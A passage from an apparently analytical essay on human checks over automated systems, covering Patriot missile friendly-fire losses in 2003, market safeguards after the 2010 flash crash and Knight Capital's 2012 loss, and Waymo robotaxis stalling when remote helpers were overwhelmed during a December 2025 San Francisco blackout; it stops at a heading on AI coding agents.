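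The accounts differ on whether anyone at the centre meant to fire. The second check failed either because the director misunderstood what the order would do, if Hawley is right, or because the confirmation repeated the original error, if Central Command is right. Suppose each battery mislabels one track in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same track in one case in a million. If the second battery repeats the first one's mistake half the time because it has the same type of radar and software, both will mislabel one track in 2,000.

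An Army board later decided that the director had had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's finding hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days of war. The two aircraft lost amount to one in 20,500 flights, but by Hawley's count American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18 percent were against friendly aircraft. The Tornado was the only one of the 11 targets engaged as an anti-radiation missile. A system can be right about friendly aircraft more than 99.99 percent of the time and still be unreliable when it reports something rare.

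The board found that the main electronic identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and that American air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. It also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

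### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the investigation reports, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

They traced the losses to decisions made years before the war. Developers had automated whatever they could and left operators to catch the errors, without testing whether people could do this. Earlier trials had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training never covered this. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

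Training was short and consisted largely of set drills. A crew could become very good at the steps of an engagement without ever practising a case where the computer was wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but said their training had not focused on identifying false alarms, so the fault lay more in the course than in the crew. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

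Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. He doubts that even good training would make people reliable monitors, for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave in "Ironies of Automation".

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. This complements Hawley's account, since he also complains that serious testing with operators comes too late to change the design.

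### Changes and later reviews

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations in war, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this put Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission could be given. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

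The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes as a step back from fully automatic engagement. Operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so they no longer need to put launchers on standby as a makeshift way to prevent unwanted firing. The Army also tested a larger battalion command post whose staff would have a wider view of the airspace than a two-person crew in a van. Instructors began using cases like those in Iraq and teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an identification check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of equipment failure.

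Hawley's later reviews were less encouraging. In a 2006 trial of upgraded software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. They had completed their training without reaching the required standard, so the trial could not separate design faults from poor preparation. By 2011 units could get more training equipment, but the Army had not adopted the teaching method Hawley's team considered most important, repeated practice on hard cases with expert feedback. The Pentagon's chief tester found that operating Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the errors still appeared when a test departed from its script, that courses were not much longer, and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient.

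He does not publish error rates for these trials, so readers cannot tell how much the changes helped. Friendly fire also happens with systems other than Patriot. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that a US Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in December 2024.

### When a veto protects

A veto is often said to keep a person in control. The 2003 losses suggest that it protects only when the operator has information that does not come from the machine's own judgement, and enough time to use it. Suppose a system labels 11 objects as missiles, of which nine are missiles and two are friendly aircraft:

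| What the crew does | Result with approval | Result with veto |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every label correctly and in time | No errors | No errors |
| Judges correctly in time for half the objects and gives no answer for the rest | 4.5 missiles not engaged, on average | 1 aircraft fired on, on average |
| Accepts every label in time | 2 aircraft fired on | 2 aircraft fired on |

Approval and veto give different results only in the middle row. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado belongs in the bottom row. They had some time, but without the codes or a link to headquarters, they had little to go on except the computer's classification, which they had been trained to believe. Requiring them to approve the launch would probably not have changed the outcome.

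Waiting can also give operators better information. In the Tornado case, the computer would probably have corrected its error after a short delay. The F/A-18 case, at least on Hawley's account, shows that operators also need to know what the machine will do next. The director could hold fire but did not know which order would allow the missiles to launch.

Two accidents cannot show how often a veto works. Nobody has published a count of the launches that Patriot crews rightly stopped, and investigators seldom examine cases in which a crew prevented a launch.

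### The case for automatic fire

Slower human control could let real missiles through. In the middle row of the table, requiring approval leaves an average of 4.5 missiles unopposed for each aircraft it saves. If the aircraft carries two people and interceptors always work, fewer people die under the veto than under approval when an unopposed missile kills more than 0.44 people on average. A single missile can kill many more. In February 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, although a software fault in the Patriot battery, not a slow crew, let it through.

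Automatic operation also has a good record against ballistic missiles, the threat it suits. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas in 2003, and that none caused damage or deaths. Hawley himself accepts a high level of automation against a mass attack, when operators who checked each missile would be overwhelmed. Patriot crews faced such an attack in June 2025, when they defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched* quotes General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, asking listeners to picture a 25- or 26-year-old lieutenant as the tactical director.

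The two errors also harm different people. A missed missile may kill hundreds of people if it hits a crowded building or carries a chemical warhead, or nobody if it lands in the desert. Shooting down a friendly aircraft nearly always kills its crew, and it makes allies less willing to fly near the battery or let it fire. After the second shootdown in 2003, this distrust left the coalition with less missile defence than a more cautious system might have provided.

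The best mode therefore depends on the threat. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when there are many incoming ballistic missiles and few friendly aircraft nearby. A rule requiring outside confirmation before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile in a crowded sky might have saved the Tornado. If the rule applied only to anti-radiation missiles, it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had labelled that track a ballistic missile.

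The Defense Science Board's other proposals would reduce the hazard without taking up the few seconds the crew has to act. The board recommended fixing the identification equipment and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would keep aircraft and missiles physically apart, as in Haddon's fifth strategy. A damaged aircraft may not be able to stay in its corridor, though, and an enemy that learns the route could use it too.

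## Electronic markets: limits that act faster than people

A Patriot crew has at least a few seconds to stop a launch. An electronic exchange can match a buyer with a seller in less than a thousandth of a second, so nobody can veto a trade while it is happening. Exchanges and regulators have largely accepted this and let programs trade at full speed within limits that other programs enforce. When trading reaches a limit, the system rejects the order or halts the market, and people decide what to do next. Much of the American system took its present form after a market crash in 2010 and one broker's loss in 2012.

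### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 percent on bad news about European debt. They fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, reconstructed the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

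At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

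High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders passed another 20,000 among themselves in the same minute, it would sell 3,600, although no new long-term buyer had appeared. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

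At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, but long for a trading program. According to CME's response, quoted in the blog post *The CME response states in part* (2010), traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. Suppose sell orders for 500 contracts arrive at once, and buy orders for 600 arrive over the next two seconds. In continuous trading, the sell orders use up the few available bids and push the price down before the buyers arrive. After a pause, the exchange can match the buy and sell orders together at one price.

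The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The market could therefore absorb the sale once enough buyers had returned. Between 2:32 and 2:45, however, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, and the program's 35,000 sales could account for the whole gap. CME Group (2010) defended the fund's trades as only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume, but much of that volume was fast traders passing contracts back and forth.

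Nobody can know whether prices would have reversed without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised both regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real and whether a disaster had occurred. Some firms switched to manual trading, but with volume up nearly tenfold, they could follow only some of their usual shares. The exchanges stayed open and sell orders kept arriving. Some trades went through at one cent and others at $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at.

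By about 3 pm people had checked their data and most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 pm levels. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed buyers from a market that was still accepting sales. A halt across all the exchanges would have stopped the sales too.

### Knight Capital

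Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. Originally, the function stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and did not retest the function.

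From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders on the faulty code.

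Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up, but could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

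The loss works out at about $10.2 million a minute. Knight ended with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short (sold without owning), a gross position of $6.65 billion. If the position grew at a steady rate and the loss was always the same share of it, an automatic limit on the gross position would have had these effects:

| Limit on gross position | Time to reach it | Loss | Loss avoided |
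|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million | Nearly all |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million | $453 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million | $391 million |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The account also held positions from other sources, so an automatic stop at $2 million might often have interrupted ordinary business. A $100 million limit would have been less disruptive and still prevented about 98 percent of the loss. If a person had taken five minutes to disconnect the router, Knight would have lost about $51 million.

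These estimates are rough, because the position probably grew faster after the technicians' mistake, and a smaller position would have been cheaper to sell.

### Checks before an order leaves

The SEC had already required automatic limits when Knight made its error. It adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. Under the rule, a broker's software must reject an order before it reaches an exchange if the order would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate.

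Suppose a customer with a $5 million limit has used $4.9 million and submits an order for $200,000. The software rejects it. The broker's staff can then call the customer, review the account and decide whether to raise the limit. The order stays out of the market however long they take. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker may not send such an order and then try to cancel it. Customers may not change their own financial limits, and the broker must record its reasons for any change after a rejection.

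A broker can weaken this safeguard by raising a limit for a busy day and forgetting to lower it. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, lists this among the problems its examiners look for.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Most of the controls checked orders before they reached the router, so they did not catch orders the router created by mistake. The firm paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

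### Price bands and timed pauses

A broker's checks limit the damage from its own orders, but thousands of orders that each pass such checks can still push a share to an absurd price. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for shares whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. These halts began only after the price had moved. Under Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced them, exchanges do not allow trades outside a moving price band.

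The band is centred on the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, according to NYSE. For shares above $3, it normally extends 5 percent each way for large companies and 10 percent for most others, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. If a large company's average is $25, its shares can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer falls to $23.75, and buyers don't accept the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, the exchange where the company is listed declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes, according to the LULD Plan. Traders cannot override the band, but they can use the pause to check the news and revise their orders before an auction sets a new price.

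Because the band follows the average, it limits how fast a price moves more than how far. If trades are evenly spaced and the price falls steadily, the five-minute average lags the price by about two and a half minutes. A share with a 5 percent band can therefore fall almost 2 percent a minute, or about 18 percent in ten minutes, without triggering a pause. This is deliberate, because a company that has just lost its main product should be able to fall in value. Haddon's fourth strategy, which changes the rate at which a hazard is released, works similarly.

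### Market-wide halts and kill switches

Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all American shares at once. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes, and they do so again at 13 percent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Exchange staff do not have to judge whether the fall is justified, and individual traders and brokers cannot opt out. The 7 percent threshold would have halted trading during the flash crash, but the threshold at the time was higher.

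A kill switch stops one firm's trading by cancelling its unfilled orders and blocking new ones, either when someone presses the switch or when the firm's exposure passes a preset amount. A firm's own risk staff can usually operate one, and so can the exchange. The firm then has to find the fault and arrange to be reconnected, and its staff can take as long as they need. European Union rules have required kill switches at exchanges and at firms that trade by algorithm since 2018.

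A kill switch leaves a firm holding the shares it has already bought, and it can cause new losses. If it stops a firm that has bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares, the firm is left holding only the futures. Staff may therefore hesitate to use it. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and without such guidance a manual switch might have made little difference.

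### Evidence on whether halts calm markets

A halt may encourage the selling it is meant to stop. Someone who needs to sell today has a reason to sell before the halt, and that reason gets stronger as prices near the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen and colleagues modeled it in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. As prices neared the threshold in their model, the circuit breaker made them more volatile and more likely to reach it.

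The Chinese stock market's fall in January 2016 fits the model. New rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, a further drop of two percentage points would shut sellers out until the next day, and the market fell that far almost at once. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. The magnet effect is a plausible explanation, but Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week.

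American exchanges used the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The index finished below the halt threshold on three of the four days, so the halts did not generally stop the decline. But it never reached the next threshold, 13 percent, and there was no rush toward it like the one in China. An industry working group reviewed the four halts in 2021, concluded that they had worked as intended and found little sign of a magnet effect. The group was not disinterested, because it included the exchanges that run the halts. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the index fell 6 percent in one day and came within about a percentage point of a halt. One day is weak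 evidence, but it shows that prices near a threshold do not always fall to it.

Trading pauses in single shares have had mixed results. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath reported in 2019 that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. SEC economists found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades under the price bands.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses on 24 August 2015. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, about three pauses each. Most of these products were funds that hold many shares. Traders price such a fund from the shares it holds, and many of those shares were not trading normally that morning. Pausing the fund gave people time, but they still lacked the prices they needed. One adviser had left orders to sell if his funds fell 15 percent,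 and they sold at losses of about 30 percent.

The case for halts is stronger when people can use the time to get missing information, as they did by 3 pm on the day of the flash crash. A short pause can also let buy orders accumulate. The idea that traders simply need time to calm down has much less support. The gap between halt thresholds also seems to matter, and China's was a third as wide as the American one.

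### Conditions for an automatic stop

Software can enforce these limits because it can measure prices and order values directly, without judging anyone's intentions, but the measure still has to track the hazard. The fund's program in 2010 used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, and it sold faster when buyers were disappearing. AI coding agents' commands can also be checked automatically, but no single number shows whether a command is harmful.

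The limits also have to be applied at a point that every order passes through. A broker's final check is such a point for the broker's orders, and an exchange is one for trades on its own market. American shares trade on many exchanges, so a pause in trading a share has to apply to all of them, or sellers will go to one that is still open.

Stopping also has to be relatively harmless. A delayed sale can cost an investor a lot of money, but exchanges can cancel some bad trades, and a market can stay closed overnight without physical danger. Air traffic managers can similarly hold flights at the gate, but they can't stop aircraft already in the air. Knight's router handled about 1 percent of American share trading, so disconnecting it would have delayed some customers' orders while other brokers continued to trade.

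## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: remote helpers overwhelmed by simultaneous requests

An exchange can stop trading without physical danger, but a driverless taxi that stops may block an intersection. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes to request confirmation from a remote helper before crossing. That evening, so many cars sent requests at once that some stood in the road waiting for a reply.

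### How a car gets advice

Waymo's software does all the driving. When it encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistance agents. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. An agent answers the request, then returns to the pool to help the next car. Nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip.

For some requests, an agent only has to check whether a car is clean, while for others the agent has to suggest a path around an obstacle. Agents cannot steer or brake, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey describes one partial exception, a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had used the tool only in training.

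According to the letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives, so a late answer usually does little harm. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that cars that ask for confirmation at a dark signal wait until an agent responds. This design requires approval before action, and its fallback state is to stand still. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced the check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

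### The evening of 20 December

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The utility's times come from Smart Cities Dive, and the mayor's messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

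| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins, and peaks two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
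| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car that is keeping a fire engine from a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests for help came in faster than its remote agents could handle them. Judging by the city's records, some problems seem to have started earlier. A surge at 5 pm cannot explain the car at the substation or the first hotline calls.

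The hotline was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

A network failure could also explain the stalled cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that a car without a stable connection will drive on until it can pull over safely. If the network was working and the agents were merely busy, this behavior may not have been triggered.

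#### Stoppages and vehicles

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 pm, but only 829 of its cars were in the affected area at any time during those hours. The number of different cars that stalled is unknown, but it cannot exceed 829. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted stoppages as cars when it wrote, in its summary of the city's hearing of 2 March 2026, that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. The Voice of San Francisco distinguished between the two after checking with the company.

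The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The 1,593 stoppages therefore add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that the count includes stops in ordinary traffic, so the dark signals did not cause all of them. Over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the other cars by hand. SFCTA counted 63 of these, though some were already parked out of the way.

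Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city found at least four such incidents in its own records. The city thinks the true number is higher because its workers had more urgent work than writing reports. It also found that Waymo cars blocked a bus or tram seven times, once for 41 minutes. The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance.

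### The staffing arithmetic

In February 2026, two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet had by then grown from the about 2,500 cars reported in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were working on the evening of the blackout. Some cars are always parked or charging, so 43 overstates the number an agent serves at once.

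Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars send requests or exactly how long agents take. The request rates in the next table are invented, and so is the assumption that each request takes an agent 30 seconds:

| Requests per car per hour | Work for each agent per hour | Share of the agent's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 minutes | 36% |
| 2 | 43 minutes | 71% |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 107% |
| 5 | 107 minutes | 179% |

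On an ordinary day, agents are busy for a third of the hour and the pool has plenty of room. If each car needs help after every 12 minutes of driving, or five times per hour of driving, the agents cannot keep up. The queue does not grow forever, because a car waiting for one answer does not make another request. An agent who answers one request every 30 seconds takes about 21.5 minutes to get through 43 cars, so each car drives for 12 minutes and then waits for about 9.5. At any moment, about 19 of the 43 cars are stopped.

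This example exaggerates the surge, since only the cars in one part of one city met dark signals. Waymo counted more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second check, 70 agents could have done the roughly 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. So the requests must have been tightly bunched, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or gone to fewer than 70 agents. All three are plausible. A crowded intersection after dark takes longer to judge than an empty one, and Waymo assigns each request only to agents certified for that type. Cars stuck behind other cars may also have sent requests.

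### A common cause

A few agents can serve many cars only because the cars usually need help at different times. If 3,000 cars each send one 30-second request an hour, an average of 25 requests are in progress at once. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 50 requests will be in progress less than once in 100,000 checks, so 70 agents look like a generous reserve.

In a blackout, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. A few hundred cars reach dark signals within minutes of one another, and because they all run the same software, they tend to be unsure about the same things. To foresee this risk, Waymo would have had to ask what single event could make most of its cars in a city request help at once, and then plan for that many requests. Using more data from normal days to measure the average more precisely would not have revealed the risk.

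In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that poor handling of the queue might have made things worse. He was speculating a few days after the event, but the problem he describes is real. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered requests mattered. If three cars stand in line, answering the last one achieves nothing until the first has moved. Software that treats each request as separate could have agents helping cars that have nowhere to go.

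### When every car stops

When a single car cannot determine how to proceed, waiting at a corner is a reasonable fallback. It is safer than guessing, and other drivers are annoyed but can go around. But when dozens of cars wait at once, they block junctions, trap one another and obstruct fire engines. They also create work for hotline staff and retrieval crews, who, like the remote helpers, are shared across the fleet. In the flash crash, trading firms' pauses were each sensible but together caused similar harm.

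Smith wants a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state an automated car enters when it cannot continue its trip. In his view, if a system simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, for cars that still need a person to fall back on.

Other companies have designed their fallbacks differently. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, requires that a truck remain safe if no remote specialist answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. That is better than stopping in a lane, but hundreds of cars pulling over in a dense city would soon fill the free kerb space. Tesla lets remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. This could clear one intersection quickly, but it would help less in a mass stoppage because each car needs its own remote driver.

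Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary. Like air traffic flow management, this works best when done early, because cars already in traffic still have to get off the road. When Waymo suspended service at 5:55 pm, for example, it let riders finish their trips, and the cars then had to park or return to the depot through the same dark streets during the hours when the city received most of its reports.

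Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo had time to do this, since the outage peaked nearly two hours before the surge in requests. But Waymo says the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. If the estimates had been right, an early suspension would have stranded passengers for little benefit.

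### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having no power. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

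Waymo was less forthcoming with data. In January it refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, claiming trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the count of stoppages. At the March hearing it would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many in-service cars each remote agent covers, or when it would have more capacity to respond. Without the times and places of the stoppages, the city cannot tell which streets the cars are likely to block in the next emergency.

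*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the senator's findings on seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None would disclose how often remote staff help its vehicles. Only Waymo had agents overseas, and about half its agents hold a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one.

Markey's staff also criticised the companies' differing latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and other companies' typical figures ranged from about 80 to 300. Such delays would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely. They had almost no effect on the stoppages in the blackout, the shortest of which was recorded at two minutes, because the cars were waiting for a free agent. Replacing the overseas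 agents with the same number in the United States would not have shortened the queue, and having some agents elsewhere keeps a local disaster from disabling the whole pool.

### Letting cars ask less often

Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of requests by removing a check. If each car in the invented example sent one request an hour instead of five, the agents would go from being unable to keep up to being busy 36 percent of the time. Waymo could add agents instead, but at five requests an hour it would need 125 just to keep pace and more to keep waits short, and it would need them within minutes.

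Whether the cars can do without the check depends on how often it prevents a mistake. Suppose that cars request checks for 2,000 crossings during a blackout, and agents prevent one dangerous crossing in every 500. Dropping the check would then cause four dangerous crossings, which may be worse than many stalled cars. If agents just approve what the car was about to do, the check adds delay and very little safety. Markey asked the companies what share of remote sessions change the vehicle's plan. The answer would help settle this, but Waymo declined to give it.

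Some evidence supports Waymo's remedy. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals, many of them presumably without help, and the city's filing lists no crash at any of them. Agents also make mistakes. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. The software did not reject that information. An agent with a long queue would probably make more such errors.

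But the remedy removes the check when intersections are most disorderly, with signals out and drivers improvising. It also depends on Waymo correctly identifying where the power is out, and it covers only dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, closed roads and evacuation routes, and telling them to cross dark intersections more decisively would not reduce those requests.

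The city therefore asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to test them in joint exercises. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to have a much larger workforce to bring in during emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. Extra staff would preserve the human check but would be idle nearly all the time, like the spare beds that hospitals find hard to keep empty.

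### New rules and later incidents

Around the time of the hearing, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got into the car and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Only one car was involved, so a fleet-wide shortage of remote agents does not explain the incident.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company has two minutes to direct its fleet out of such an area. The emergency provisions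 took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The 30-second rule addresses the hotline's long waits, but it does not ensure that a car gets moved once the call is answered. In December, the city sent Waymo two messages to avoid the area of a fire before dispatchers reported that one of its cars was fully blocking the street. An order to leave could also create another surge in requests for remote help if many cars have to turn around at once on congested roads.

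Three days after the provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. This time the common cause was the crowd going home. Some of the cars ran out of power and needed a tow truck, so advice from a remote agent could not get them moving.

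## AI coding agents: approving commands and reviewing code

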